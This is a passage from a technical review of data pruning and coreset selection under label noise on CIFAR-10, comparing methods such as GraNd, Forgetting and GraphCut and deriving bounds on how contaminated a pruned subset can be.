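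The choice of baseline can reverse the order of two methods. At the same kept fraction, k-Center Greedy reached 41.7% accuracy under noise, which is 34.1 points below the survey's baseline and 32.9 below *HyperCore*'s. GraNd thus appears less robust than k-Center Greedy in the survey and more robust in *HyperCore*. In both, the network trained on GraNd's subset is no more accurate than chance, while the one trained on k-Center Greedy's subset is right four times as often.

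GraNd's loss looks smaller in *HyperCore* because its accuracy had less far to fall. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so a method that starts at 41.3% can lose only about 31 points. Dividing the loss by the largest possible fall corrects for this:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{noisy}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - 1/C}$$

On this scale, GraNd lost 99% of its advantage over guessing when measured with the survey's baseline and 98% when measured with *HyperCore*'s, so the disagreement nearly disappears.

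Even with rescaling, a method that does poorly on clean data has little accuracy to lose, and a method would lose none if a network learned nothing from its subsets. In the survey, at $k$ = 10%, the forgetting method fell 0.6 points, from 67.0% to 66.4%, while random selection fell 7.9 points, from 75.7% to 67.8%. Random selection was still 1.4 points ahead under noise, compared with 8.7 points ahead on clean data. With five runs each, the standard error of the 1.4-point difference is about 0.9, so the two methods may be equally good under noise, but the smaller loss does not show that forgetting is the better choice.

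Accuracy is occasionally higher with noise than without it. For GraphCut at $k$ = 10%, the difference was 0.9 points, but this is less than the spread between runs, and the clean figure comes from another group's experiment. Running the clean and corrupted versions together, with the same code and seeds, would make such differences easier to interpret.

### Random selection as a baseline

Random selection shows the effect of training on a smaller data set that contains errors, without the effect of a method's choices. Any difference in accuracy between a method's subset and a random one therefore reflects those choices, apart from variation between runs. For this to hold, the random subset must come from equally corrupted data, follow the same class budgets and go through the same final training. The comparison needs no clean run, so the disagreement over GraNd's baseline does not affect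 the finding that GraNd finished 57.2 points below random selection at $k$ = 10%.

Leaving out random selection can make an improvement look much larger than it is. Moser and colleagues include it in the clean CIFAR-10 results of *HyperCore* but not in the results under noise. The noisy runs are the same as in the survey, so the missing figure can be taken from there. At $k$ = 10%, the *HyperCore* method reached 70.0%, which is 59.4 points more than GraNd but only 2.2 more than random selection.

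Random selection is also worth including because scoring requires at least a short training run, and sometimes several. In the survey's timings, selection and training with GraNd took 125 minutes, the longest of any method. A method has to beat random selection by enough to justify the extra time.

### Measuring which labels a method keeps

Accuracy measures how well a model trained on the selected data performs, but not which examples the method selected. When researchers know which labels are wrong, they can also calculate subset contamination, the share of selected examples that are mislabelled.

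A subset with few wrong labels is not always useful for training. Park and colleagues tested SmallLoss, which keeps the examples with the lowest losses, on CIFAR-10N's Random labels, of which about 18% are wrong. When SmallLoss kept a fifth of the data, only 0.1% of the labels in the subset were wrong, but training on it with SOP+, which can correct labels, gave 77.6% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for a random subset. Ordinary training, which cannot correct labels, gave similar accuracy on both, with 75.0% for SmallLoss and 75.6% for the random subset. Images with very low losses are mostly easy ones, from which a network learns little, and choosing them cancelled the benefit of avoiding wrong labels.

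Subsets with the same share of wrong labels can also differ in how harmful those labels are. Park and colleagues compared two subsets, each with 17% of its labels wrong. SOP+ corrected 90% of the errors in one and 62% in the other.

Other measures treat selection as a detection problem, in which removing an example amounts to flagging its label as wrong. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the share of wrong labels that the method removes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct labels that it removes. Together with the noise rate they determine the kept fraction and the contamination:

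$$k = 1 - \varepsilon\,\text{TPR} - (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{FPR} \qquad \text{contamination} = \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\text{TPR})}{k}$$

A detector's usefulness depends on the noise rate as well as its TPR and FPR. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10%, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% would remove 4,500 wrong labels and 4,500 correct ones, reducing contamination to 1.2%. At ε = 1%, it would remove 450 wrong labels and 4,950 correct ones, or eleven correct labels for every wrong one.

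Moser and colleagues define TPR and FPR differently in *HyperCore*. For each class, their method trains a small network to place images with that label close to a central point and other images further away. For the class "cat", the TPR is the share of images labelled "cat" that lie within a chosen distance of the centre, and the FPR is the share of all other images that do. The method chooses the distance that maximises the TPR minus the FPR (Youden's J) and keeps the images labelled "cat" that lie within it.

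These rates use the assigned labels, even when those labels are wrong, so a truck labelled "cat" that lies near the centre counts as a true positive. At ε = 10%, a network that perfectly separated real cats from everything else would have a TPR of 90%, because a tenth of the images labelled "cat" show something else. Its FPR would be about 1.1%, because 500 cats carry other labels, and J would be 0.89. A network that had memorised every label, including the wrong ones, would have a J of 1 but remove none of the wrong labels. Moser and colleagues interpret their high TPR as a sign that the method excludes corrupted samples, but rates defined this way cannot establish that.

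AUROC compares the scores of corrupted and clean examples without requiring a cut-off. A value of 0.5 means the score does not separate the two groups on average, and 1 means every corrupted example scores above every clean one. A high value is good for a method that keeps low-scoring examples and bad for one that keeps high-scoring examples, such as GraNd.

AUROC averages over the whole ranking, so it can mislead about a method that uses only one end of it. Suppose a method keeps the 5,000 lowest-scoring images from a set of 50,000 in which 5,000 have wrong labels. If the score places 4,500 of the wrong labels at the very top and the other 500 at the very bottom, its AUROC is 0.9, yet the kept subset contains 500 wrong labels, about as many as a random subset would. If the score instead spreads the wrong labels evenly over the upper half of the clean images, its AUROC is only 0.75, but the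 kept subset contains no wrong labels. An attacker who can push a few hundred poisoned examples to the favoured end of the ranking would barely change the AUROC.

### Failures that average accuracy can hide

Average accuracy gives every test image equal weight, so good results on most classes can make up for a disaster in one. A CIFAR-10 model that is right 95% of the time in nine classes and 5% of the time in the tenth has an average accuracy of 86%. So does a model that is right 86% of the time in every class. With 100 equally common classes, the complete failure of one costs at most a single percentage point. Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy that the model reaches in any class, exposes such failures:

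$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{c}\ A_c$$

Data pruning can create accuracy gaps between classes even without label noise. The DRoP study, which Artem Vysogorets, Kartik Ahuja and Julia Kempe presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, measured accuracy for each class and found that existing pruning methods can produce strongly biased models. Such a model can have respectable average accuracy but very poor accuracy on one class. In the study's theoretical example, two classes follow bell curves of different widths. The boundary with the lowest average error makes more mistakes on the wider class, and keeping more examples of that class shifts the boundary to reduce those mistakes.

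The DRoP method gives larger budgets to classes in which a preliminary model makes more errors on validation data, then selects at random within each class. It improved worst-class accuracy with a tolerable drop in average accuracy. Label noise could undermine the method, because a class with many wrong validation labels would look difficult and receive a larger budget. If its training labels were equally bad, the kept subset would contain more errors. Equal budgets, as in the DeepCore protocol, avoid this mistake but do not give more examples to the classes that need them.

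Tan and colleagues also checked individual classes after MoSo had removed 80% of the clean CIFAR-100 data. The class accuracies before and after pruning had a rank correlation of 0.913. They concluded that pruning had not particularly helped or harmed any class. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the classes, so it would be perfect even if the weakest class fell from 40% to zero while the others kept their accuracy.

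Relabelling aimed at one class is much more likely to make a single class fail than symmetric noise, which spreads its errors evenly over the classes. A test of such an attack therefore needs to report worst-class accuracy as well as average accuracy.

If the attacker wants something narrower still, such as one misclassified photograph or a working backdoor, the relevant measure is the attack success rate:

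$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attacked test inputs that get the attacker's answer}}{\text{all attacked test inputs}}$$

When measuring an attack's success rate, researchers should leave out inputs for which the attacker's answer is correct, since a model without a backdoor would also give that answer. They should also measure how often a clean model gives the attacker's answer on the remaining inputs. An attack on one photograph either succeeds or fails, so researchers need to repeat it many times with different targets to get a meaningful success rate. Random relabelling has no target, so this measure doesn't apply to it.

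The attack success rate covers only the attacks that the researcher tried. It can also be low because the selection method ruined the model, since a model that guesses uniformly among ten classes gives the attacker's answer only about 10% of the time. The rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy on ordinary inputs.

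## What random relabelling does to each kind of selection method

A ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 reaches 95.6% accuracy with correct labels and 90.8% when a random tenth of them are wrong. Selection can almost remove this loss or make it far worse. In their survey, Moser and colleagues tested random selection and eleven other methods on data with this label noise. At $k$ = 10%, the best method reached 77.5% accuracy and the worst 10.6%.

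### Accuracy with a tenth of the labels wrong

Each cell shows accuracy with 10% wrong labels, followed in brackets by the accuracy that Guo and colleagues measured with correct ones.

| Method | k = 1% | k = 10% | k = 30% | k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.6 (36.7) | 67.8 (75.7) | 84.5 (90.2) | 88.2 (93.3) |
| GraphCut | 41.3 (42.8) | 77.5 (76.6) | 87.6 (87.8) | 87.8 (93.2) |
| CAL | 36.8 (37.8) | 71.3 (71.8) | 83.9 (86.0) | 89.1 (89.4) |
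| Forgetting | 35.0 (35.2) | 66.4 (67.0) | 88.9 (91.7) | 91.0 (94.1) |
| Facility Location | 29.5 (38.9) | 51.3 (74.7) | 75.8 (91.4) | 84.9 (93.9) |
| DeepFool | 25.3 (27.6) | 43.9 (60.8) | 77.0 (90.0) | 86.6 (94.1) |
| k-Center Greedy | 16.1 (31.1) | 41.7 (75.8) | 73.8 (90.9) | 83.9 (93.9) |
| Craig | 24.8 (31.7) | 31.7 (60.2) | 58.4 (88.4) | 81.4 (93.3) |
| Glister | 24.5 (32.9) | 31.7 (66.3) | 57.2 (90.9) | 80.6 (94.0) |
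| GradMatch | 23.0 (30.8) | 31.4 (61.5) | 55.6 (87.4) | 80.3 (92.9) |
| Herding | 11.1 (34.8) | 11.7 (63.5) | 50.1 (80.1) | 79.1 (88.0) |
| GraNd | 11.1 (26.7) | 10.6 (52.7) | 44.8 (91.2) | 79.4 (94.6) |

Only GraphCut, CAL and Forgetting beat random selection at any kept fraction in this table, and none beats it at all four. Results on clean data are a poor guide to results under noise. At $k$ = 10%, k-Center Greedy matched random selection on clean data but fell 26 points behind it under noise. At $k$ = 50%, GraNd had the best result of the twelve methods on clean data and the second-worst under noise.

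The table gives each method's accuracy but not how many wrong labels it kept, so most of the explanations below for the differences in accuracy are untested. They are based on the selection rules, the code that Guo and colleagues released, and other experiments with the same scores.

### A worked example with ten images

The methods select within one class at a time, using the assigned labels. Suppose ten images are labelled "truck", but two of them show frogs. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each image's position in feature space is a single number and that the network splits its probability between "truck" and one other class.

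| Image | True class | Position | Probability of "truck" | Length of error vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | truck | 0 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| B | truck | 1 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| C | truck | 2 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| D | truck | 3 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| E | truck | 4 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| F | truck | 5 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| G | truck | 6 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| H | truck | 7 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| I | frog | 18 | 0.05 | 1.34 |
| J | frog | 20 | 0.02 | 1.39 |

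A hardness rule that keeps the three examples with the longest error vectors selects J, I and H, two of which have wrong labels. A random choice of three would include 0.6 wrong labels on average.

A coverage rule such as k-Center Greedy adds the image farthest from everything kept so far. If it starts with D, it takes J next, at a distance of 17. Image I is now 2 away from its nearest kept image and H is 4 away, so it picks H third, and one of the three kept images has a wrong label.

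If J were the only frog and example I were an ordinary truck near the middle of the group, the hardness rule would keep J, H and G, and the coverage rule would again keep D, J and H. Each subset would contain one wrong label. The hardness rule keeps as many wrong labels as fit in its subset, whereas the coverage rule can keep just one from each cluster.

### GraNd

GraNd keeps the images with the longest gradients. Guo and colleagues use only the gradient of the network's last layer, which makes the score easy to write out. This layer multiplies the feature vector $h(x)$ by a matrix of weights and adds one bias per class. The gradient for the biases is the error vector $p(x)-y$, and the gradient for the weights is that vector multiplied by each feature in turn. The combined length is

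$$\lVert \nabla \ell(x,y)\rVert_2 = \lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2\,\sqrt{1+\lVert h(x)\rVert_2^2}$$

EL2N averages the first factor over training runs. A wrong label on an easy image raises this factor sharply, while the second factor does not depend on the label, so relabelling an easy image moves it from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

In Paul and colleagues' experiment with 10% random labels, the best subsets left out more of the highest-scoring images than the best subsets of clean data did, which supports this part of the explanation.

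Accuracy alone is not enough to tell how many of the labels in GraNd's subset were wrong. If 90% were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, each of the ten true classes would make up a tenth of the images under every label, so the labels would carry no information. A subset with fewer wrong labels could give similar accuracy, because the correctly labelled images that GraNd keeps are ones the scoring network found hard, and a small set of hard images trains a poor model even without noise.

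GraNd's accuracy under noise stayed between 10.6% and 11.9% at every kept fraction $k$ up to 10%. At $k$ = 20%, the 5,000 wrong labels could fill at most half of the subset, and accuracy rose to 25.4%.

### k-Center Greedy and Facility Location

For each label $c$, k-Center Greedy repeatedly adds

$$x_{\text{next}} = \underset{x \in T_c \setminus S}{\arg\max}\ \min_{x' \in S}\ d(x,x')$$

where $T_c$ is the set of images labelled $c$ and $d$ is distance in feature space. A frog labelled "truck" probably lies far from the real trucks, so the method treats it as part of an uncovered region. In *HyperCore*, Moser and colleagues similarly argue that mislabelled images tend to fall farther from the centre of their assigned class.

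The effect should appear from the first few picks. At $k$ = 0.1%, k-Center Greedy keeps five images per class. Guo and colleagues draw the first at random, and each of the other four is the image farthest from those already chosen. With noisy labels, accuracy was 12.6%, compared with 20.4% for random selection. With clean labels, the gap was much smaller, at 18.5% compared with 21.0%.

Unlike GraNd, k-Center Greedy is less likely to select a frog image if it has already selected a similar one. This may be why its accuracy at $k$ = 10% fell to 41.7% rather than to chance.

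Facility Location also rewards coverage, but it adds up the similarity of every image to its closest kept image, whereas k-Center Greedy uses only the worst-covered image. Facility Location can still pick mislabelled images. In an idealised example, suppose 5,000 images are labelled "truck", of which 4,500 show trucks and about 56 show each of the other nine classes. Let the similarity be 1 between images of the same true class and 0 otherwise. The first truck picked raises the total by 4,500. A second truck adds nothing because all trucks are already covered, but the first image from each other class adds about 56, so nine of the first ten picks have wrong labels.

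The example exaggerates the problem, because real trucks differ from one another and adding more of them does improve coverage. But the measured result is in the same direction, with Facility Location falling from 74.7% to 51.3% at $k$ = 10%. In *SubZeroCore*, Moser and colleagues respond to this weakness by giving less weight to images in sparse regions.

### Craig, GradMatch and Glister

Gradient-matching methods look for a subset $S$ and weights $\gamma_j$ that make this difference small:

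$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i\in T} \nabla \ell(x_i,y_i) - \sum_{j\in S} \gamma_j \nabla \ell(x_j,y_j) \Big\rVert$$

Wrong labels contribute heavily to the first sum. Suppose the network gives every image a probability of 0.9 for its true class and 0.1 for one other class. The error vector is about 0.14 long if the label is right and usually about 1.35 if it is wrong. Among 5,000 images labelled "truck", the 500 wrong labels contribute a total length of about 675, slightly more than the 636 from the 4,500 correct ones.

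Reproducing the corrupted gradient cannot fully explain why Craig and GradMatch reached less than 32% at $k$ = 10%, because training on the full corrupted data follows exactly that gradient and still reaches 90.8%. The choice of images used to approximate the gradient must also be part of the problem. Both methods match the scoring network's gradient at one moment, whereas the final network starts again from new random weights.

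The released code suggests why so many of these images might be mislabelled. GradMatch repeatedly adds the image whose gradient has the largest inner product with the part of the target still unmatched. The code does not divide by the gradient's length, so when two gradients point the same way, it ranks the longer one higher. It also discards any pick that ends up with a weight of zero, so the final subset can be smaller than its budget.

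Craig applies the Facility Location rule to distances between gradients. Images whose labels the network already predicts have short gradients, so they lie near the origin and a few selected images cover thousands of them. Mislabelled images have long gradients that point in different directions, so many more must be selected to cover them. Craig gives a larger weight to an image that stands for many others, which keeps the overall gradient about right, but the network still trains on few different images with correct labels.

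Glister should have an advantage because it scores a subset by its effect on separate validation data. By default, however, the code uses the training set for validation, so wrong labels affect both the candidates and the data used to score them. It ranks candidates by the inner product between their gradient and the average validation gradient for the same label, which again favours long gradients. The code is supposed to update this average after each pick, but it misspells an argument name, so the update probably never runs.

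These details would explain why three methods with different objectives performed so similarly under noise. Their accuracies were 31.7%, 31.4% and 31.7% at $k$ = 10%, and 39.2%, 37.7% and 40.2% at $k$ = 20%.

### Herding

Herding is the hardest result to explain. The method adds the image that brings the mean of the kept set closest to the mean of the whole class:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \underset{x \in T_c \setminus S}{\arg\min}\ \Big\lVert \mu_c - \frac{1}{|S|+1}\Big(h(x) + \sum_{x'\in S} h(x')\Big) \Big\rVert$$

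Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of all images labelled $c$. A tenth of them have wrong labels, which shifts the mean slightly, so a subset that reproduces the mean should still consist mostly of correctly labelled images. However, Herding's accuracy at $k$ = 10% was 11.7%, close to chance.

A simple calculation shows how badly the rule and the result fit together. Take a direction in feature space along which real trucks average +1 and everything else labelled "truck" averages −1. The mean of the class is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. For a subset with 90% wrong labels to have the same mean, its few real trucks would have to average $x$, where

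$$0.1x - 0.9 = 0.8 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = 17$$

They would have to be 17 times as far out as the average truck, and still five times as far out with 70% contamination.

Guo and colleagues point out that Herding was designed for fixed features drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and that it might do better with features from a fully trained network. Poor features could explain why Herding did worse than random selection on clean data at every fraction kept, but they do not readily explain a fall to chance accuracy.

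Under label noise, Herding performs much like GraNd, which favours outliers. Herding and GraNd reached 26.0% and 25.4% respectively at $k$ = 20%, and 79.1% and 79.4% at $k$ = 50%. This could be because the Herding implementation chose distant images where the published rule calls for close ones. Counting the wrong labels in a Herding subset would test this conjecture.

### DeepFool and CAL

DeepFool keeps the images whose predicted class flips after the smallest change to the picture. It does not use the assigned label, so a frog that the network confidently recognises gets low priority even when it is labelled "truck". DeepFool still lost 16.9 points at $k$ = 10%, more than twice the 7.9 points that random selection lost.

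The extra damage has two plausible causes. Training the scoring network on a wrong label pulls its prediction for that image towards the wrong class, which can bring the image closer to the boundary. Wrong labels may also do more harm among ambiguous images, because the subset contains fewer typical images to counteract them. If about 10% of the labels in DeepFool's subset were wrong, the same as in a random subset, the second cause would have to account for most of the extra damage.

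CAL compares an image's predicted probabilities with those of its neighbours. The code uses ten neighbours, $N(x)$, and a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in N(x)} \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\big) + \text{KL}\big(p(x')\,\Vert\,p(x)\big)\Big]$$

As published, CAL keeps the images with the highest scores, but the code released by Guo and colleagues keeps those with the lowest. The code therefore selects images for which the network's predictions are similar to its predictions for their neighbours.

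The clean results fit this reversed rule. A method that selects ambiguous images usually does badly with small subsets and well with large ones. DeepFool, for example, reached 60.8% at $k$ = 10% and 94.1% at $k$ = 50%. CAL showed the opposite pattern, with 71.8% at $k$ = 10% but only 89.4% at $k$ = 50%, almost four points below random selection.

The reversal probably helps under noise. The code looks for neighbours only among images with the same assigned label, so an ordinary truck has thousands of similar trucks near it, for which the network makes similar predictions. A frog labelled "truck" has at most a few dozen other frogs nearby, and some of its ten neighbours may be other animals or vehicles. Its score will tend to be higher than an ordinary truck's, although a tight group of mislabelled frogs could still be selected. The code also finds neighbours using features from a separate,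 pretrained ResNet-18, which the corrupted labels cannot have affected.

If the survey used the code as released, its CAL result is weak evidence of how the published method performs. Keeping the images with the highest scores would favour those that disagree with their neighbours, and many of those could be mislabelled.

### Forgetting

Under noise, Forgetting lost only 0.6 points at $k$ = 10%, and it had the highest accuracy of all twelve methods from $k$ = 30% to 60%. This is unexpected because the method selects the most forgotten images. Toneva and colleagues found that mislabelled images are forgotten the most, which suggests that the method should fail. The way the code counts images that the network never learns probably explains the result.

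With $a_t = 1$ if the prediction matches the label at check $t$ and $a_t = 0$ otherwise, the number of forgetting events is

$$F(x) = \sum_t \mathbf{1}\left[a_t = 1 \text{ and } a_{t+1} = 0\right]$$

If the network never predicts an image's assigned label, it cannot forget that image, so $F(x) = 0$. Toneva and colleagues treat such images as forgotten infinitely often when they sort the data, but the code by Guo and colleagues leaves the count at zero.

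Three possible histories over ten epochs show the effect:

| Image | Prediction matches label? | Count in the DeepCore code | Value used by Toneva and colleagues for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy truck | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous truck | 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Frog labelled "truck" | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | infinite |

The code ranks the ambiguous truck first and ties the mislabelled frog with the easy truck at the bottom. The rule of Toneva and colleagues ranks the frog first. One version of the method can therefore discard the wrong label while the other keeps it, even when both use the same training history.

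The length of the scoring run also affects the forgetting counts. In ten epochs an image can be forgotten at most five times, and the network may not have time to memorise many wrong labels. The finding that mislabelled images are forgotten most comes from a full training run. In a longer scoring run, the network could learn and forget more of the wrong labels, which would raise the mislabelled images' counts even in the DeepCore code.

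Moser and colleagues did not vary the counting rule or the length of the scoring run, so neither effect has been tested under noise. On clean data, much longer scoring runs make the method less accurate.

### GraphCut

The survey gives GraphCut's objective as the sum of similarities between kept images. Maximising that sum would reward near-duplicates, although the survey describes the method as minimising redundancy. A common form of the objective has two parts:

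$$f(S) = \sum_{x\in T_c}\sum_{x'\in S} \text{sim}(x,x') \;-\; \sum_{x\in S}\sum_{x'\in S} \text{sim}(x,x')$$

The first sum rewards images that resemble many others with the same label, and the second penalises images that resemble those already kept. Adding an image $x$ changes the value by

$$2\text{-part gain:}\quad \sum_{x'\in T_c}\text{sim}(x,x') - 2\sum_{x'\in S}\text{sim}(x,x') - \text{sim}(x,x)$$

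While few images have been kept, the reward dominates. In the ten-image example, if similarity falls steadily from 1 for identical positions to 0 at a distance of ten, the first pick is D or E, with a gain of 5.4. Each frog would add only 0.8. The next two picks are also trucks.

The class of 5,000 images used above for Facility Location shows what happens later. The first truck adds 4,499 to the objective, and an image from one of the other classes adds about 55. Each truck that the method keeps lowers the gain from the next one by 2, so GraphCut goes on picking only trucks until it has about 2,200 of them, or 44% of the class. After that, mislabelled images start to offer larger gains. The contamination and the accuracy lost compare as follows:

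| Kept fraction | Contamination in the idealised class | Points lost by GraphCut | Points lost by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 60% | 16.7% | 7.2 | 4.8 |

GraphCut's losses under noise closely follow its predicted contamination. At $k$ = 50%, its predicted contamination is the same as random selection's, and the two methods lose almost the same amount. At $k$ = 60%, GraphCut is predicted to keep every wrong label, and it loses more than random selection.

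This agreement supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the calculation assumes that the two sums have equal weight and that similarity depends only on the true class, and the contamination of the real subsets is unknown. The explanation does show how GraphCut and Facility Location can differ by 26 points at $k$ = 10% even though they belong to the same mathematical family. GraphCut begins with images that have many similar neighbours, while Facility Location picks images that its earlier picks do not cover.

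### How the damage depends on the kept fraction

The methods that wrong labels harm most lose the most accuracy when they keep between 10% and 20% of the data. GraNd lost 6 points at $k$ = 0.1%, 42 at 10%, 53 at 20%, 15 at 50% and 5 at 90%.

At $k$ = 0.1%, GraNd had little accuracy to lose, because it reached only 17.7% even with correct labels. As $k$ grows, accuracy with correct labels rises quickly, so there is more to lose, and wrong labels can still fill much of the subset. Beyond $k$ = 20%, a method that has already selected most of the wrong labels has mostly correct ones left to add, so the share of wrong labels in the subset falls.

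At $k$ = 90%, every method keeps nearly the same images, and all the accuracies lie between 90.0% and 91.9%. Better selection could still raise accuracy, since the 5,000 images a method discards could in principle be exactly the 5,000 with wrong labels, and training on a random 90% of the clean data gives 95.2%. None of the methods came close to 95.2%, so none can have removed most of the wrong labels without also losing useful images.

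A few subsets gave better results than the full corrupted dataset, which reached 90.8%. CAL reached 91.9% at $k$ = 90%, and Forgetting reached 91.5% at $k$ = 60%. Both differences are large compared with the variation between runs. Forgetting's 91.0% at $k$ = 50% is too close to 90.8% to count as an improvement.

Discarding data can help if it removes enough wrong labels to make up for the lost images. With clean labels, training on a random 30% of CIFAR-10 gives 90.2% accuracy, and a random 40% gives 92.1%. A clean random subset would therefore need only about a third of the images to match training on the whole corrupted set. A larger subset can match it even with some wrong labels.

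Moser and colleagues interpret CAL's result as confirmation of a scaling law, in which error falls faster as a well-chosen data set grows than as a random one does:

$$\text{error}(S) \propto |S|^{-\beta'} \quad\text{with}\quad \beta' > \beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the exponent for random subsets. An exponent describes how error changes over a range of sizes, so a single subset that beats the full data cannot establish one. CAL also did slightly worse than random selection at $k$ = 30%. Removing some wrong labels is enough to explain its advantage at 90%.

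## When a pruned subset is dirtier than a random one

GraNd's fall to 10.6% accuracy suggests, but does not prove, that nearly all the labels it kept were wrong. Horváth and colleagues bound a subset's contamination before anyone trains on it, using the noise rate, the kept fraction and the AUROC of the score used to select it.

Their bound covers any choice of wrong labels made before training of the scoring networks begins, as long as ε is below one half.

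### Counting pairs

Let $A$ be the AUROC, $q$ the subset contamination, and $c = kq$ the share of the whole training set that is both mislabelled and kept. Selection then divides the training set into four groups:

| | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | $c$ | $\varepsilon - c$ |
| Correct label | $k - c$ | $1 - \varepsilon - k + c$ |

Suppose the method keeps the highest scores, and ignore ties. The bound takes three steps:

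1. Pair every correctly labelled example that the method kept with every mislabelled one that it discarded. This gives $(k-c)(\varepsilon-c)N^2$ pairs.
2. In each of these pairs the correctly labelled example has the higher score, because it made the cut and the other did not.
3. The training set contains $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)N^2$ pairs of one wrong and one correct label. By the definition of AUROC, the correctly labelled example scores higher in a share $1-A$ of them. The pairs from step 1 cannot outnumber these.

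Dividing by $N^2$ gives

$$(k-c)(\varepsilon-c) \le (1-A)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

A random subset has $c = k\varepsilon$ on average. For a cleaner subset, with $c$ below $k\varepsilon$, the left side is larger than $k(1-k)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is possible only if $1-A$ is larger than $k(1-k)$. So once

$$A \ge 1 - k(1-k)$$

the subset cannot be cleaner than a random one. The threshold is 0.91 at $k$ = 10%, 0.81 at $k$ = 25% and 0.75 at $k$ = 50%, where it is lowest. This explains the definition of loss-aligned corruption: wrong labels are loss-aligned if the loss ranks them above correct ones with an AUROC of at least 3/4. Below that value the argument condemns no kept fraction, and the further $A$ rises above it, the wider the range of fractions it condemns.

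With perfect ranking, $A = 1$, the right side is zero and the contamination reaches its maximum, $\min(1, \varepsilon/k)$. Between the threshold and 1, solving for $q$ gives the least contamination that the subset can have:

$$q \ \ge\ \frac{k+\varepsilon-\sqrt{(k-\varepsilon)^2+4(1-A)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{2k}$$

| AUROC | ε = 10%, k = 10% | ε = 10%, k = 50% | ε = 25%, k = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
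| 0.91 | 10% | 16% | 48% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 18% | 61% |
| 0.99 | 70% | 20% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 100% |

No stronger limit follows from the AUROC alone, since some rankings make the two sides of the inequality equal.

Averaging scores over several networks, as Paul and colleagues did, can increase the contamination of the selected subset. On the Aggregate labels of CIFAR-10N, the loss of one small network has an AUROC of 0.82, and the mean loss of three has 0.92. For a method that keeps the highest-loss quarter, this improvement raises the guaranteed contamination from 10% to 22%.

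The same reasoning covers importance sampling, which keeps all the data but visits some examples more often during training. If the chance of a visit is proportional to the score, mislabelled examples receive exactly a share $\varepsilon x$ of the visits, where $x$ is their mean score divided by the mean score of the whole data set. Sampling in proportion to loss therefore visits mislabelled examples more often than uniform sampling would whenever their mean loss is above the overall mean.

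### Why a useful score must rise and then fall

Keeping the lowest-scoring examples instead of the highest-scoring ones turns an AUROC of 0.92 into 0.08. Counting the opposite pairs, in which a mislabelled example is kept and a correct one is discarded, shows that a subset is never dirtier than a random one when $A \le k(1-k)$. Reversing a loss ranking therefore reliably avoids loss-aligned errors.

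Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tested this with 30% random relabelling on CIFAR-10, MNIST's handwritten digits and synthetic data. Keeping the examples with the highest EL2N or forgetting scores failed completely, whereas keeping those with the lowest raised accuracy at first by removing wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, keeping the lowest EL2N scores came close to an oracle that removed all the wrong labels first. For the forgetting score, they trained for 200 epochs and followed Toneva and colleagues' rule for images that the network never learned. Its failure here is consistent with the suspicion that the method's surprisingly good result in the DeepCore survey came from a different rule and a short scoring run, although the networks and noise rates also differed.

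When $k$ is small, a low-loss subset can also be almost clean and still train a model little or no better than a random subset does. In Park and colleagues' SmallLoss experiment, an almost clean fifth of the data did no better than a random fifth. Horváth and colleagues found a small gain with GMM-select, which keeps the examples whose losses most resemble those of correct labels. Only 0.05% of the labels in its quarter of CIFAR-10 were wrong, against 25% in a random quarter, but accuracy was only 77.4%, against 74.7% for the random quarter.

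Theory also gives a reason to want difficult examples. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a linear classifier trained with squared loss on Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions. With all $N$ examples, the error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/N}$. If data are abundant, the labels are correct and the selector knows the true boundary, keeping only the $2d$ examples nearest that boundary makes the error shrink like $d/N$, the best possible rate. In 40 dimensions, that means keeping 80 examples, however large $N$ is.

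In this analysis, difficulty is distance from the boundary, regardless of the assigned label, so a typical frog labelled "truck" would count as easy and be left out. A loss, however, is high for both that frog and an ambiguous truck. In an experiment on a quarter of CIFAR-10, ranking by gradient length gave 88.7% accuracy on clean data, about two points more than the rank-variance score described next, but 10.0% after corruption. To keep the accuracy on clean data and avoid the collapse, a score has to rise with the loss while the loss reflects ambiguity, and fall where the loss mostly reflects wrong labels.

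### Two scores built from ranks

The two scores of Horváth and colleagues use the same cheap ingredients:

1. Train $K$ small networks, called proxies, independently on the corrupted data. The CIFAR experiments use three, each of a different design, and record the losses after 20 epochs.
2. For each proxy, replace the losses by ranks $\rho$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest loss in the data set.
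3. For each example, compute the mean rank $\bar\rho$ and one of the scores below, then keep the examples with the highest scores.

$$\text{DR-IS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\rho_j^2-\bar\rho^{\,2} \qquad\qquad \text{TRV} = \bar\rho\,(1-\bar\rho)$$

DR-IS, short for disagreement-regularized importance sampling, is the variance of an example's ranks. It is high when the proxies disagree about how hard the example is. TRV, total rank variance, is highest when the mean rank is one half, so it selects examples of middling difficulty. The two are related by

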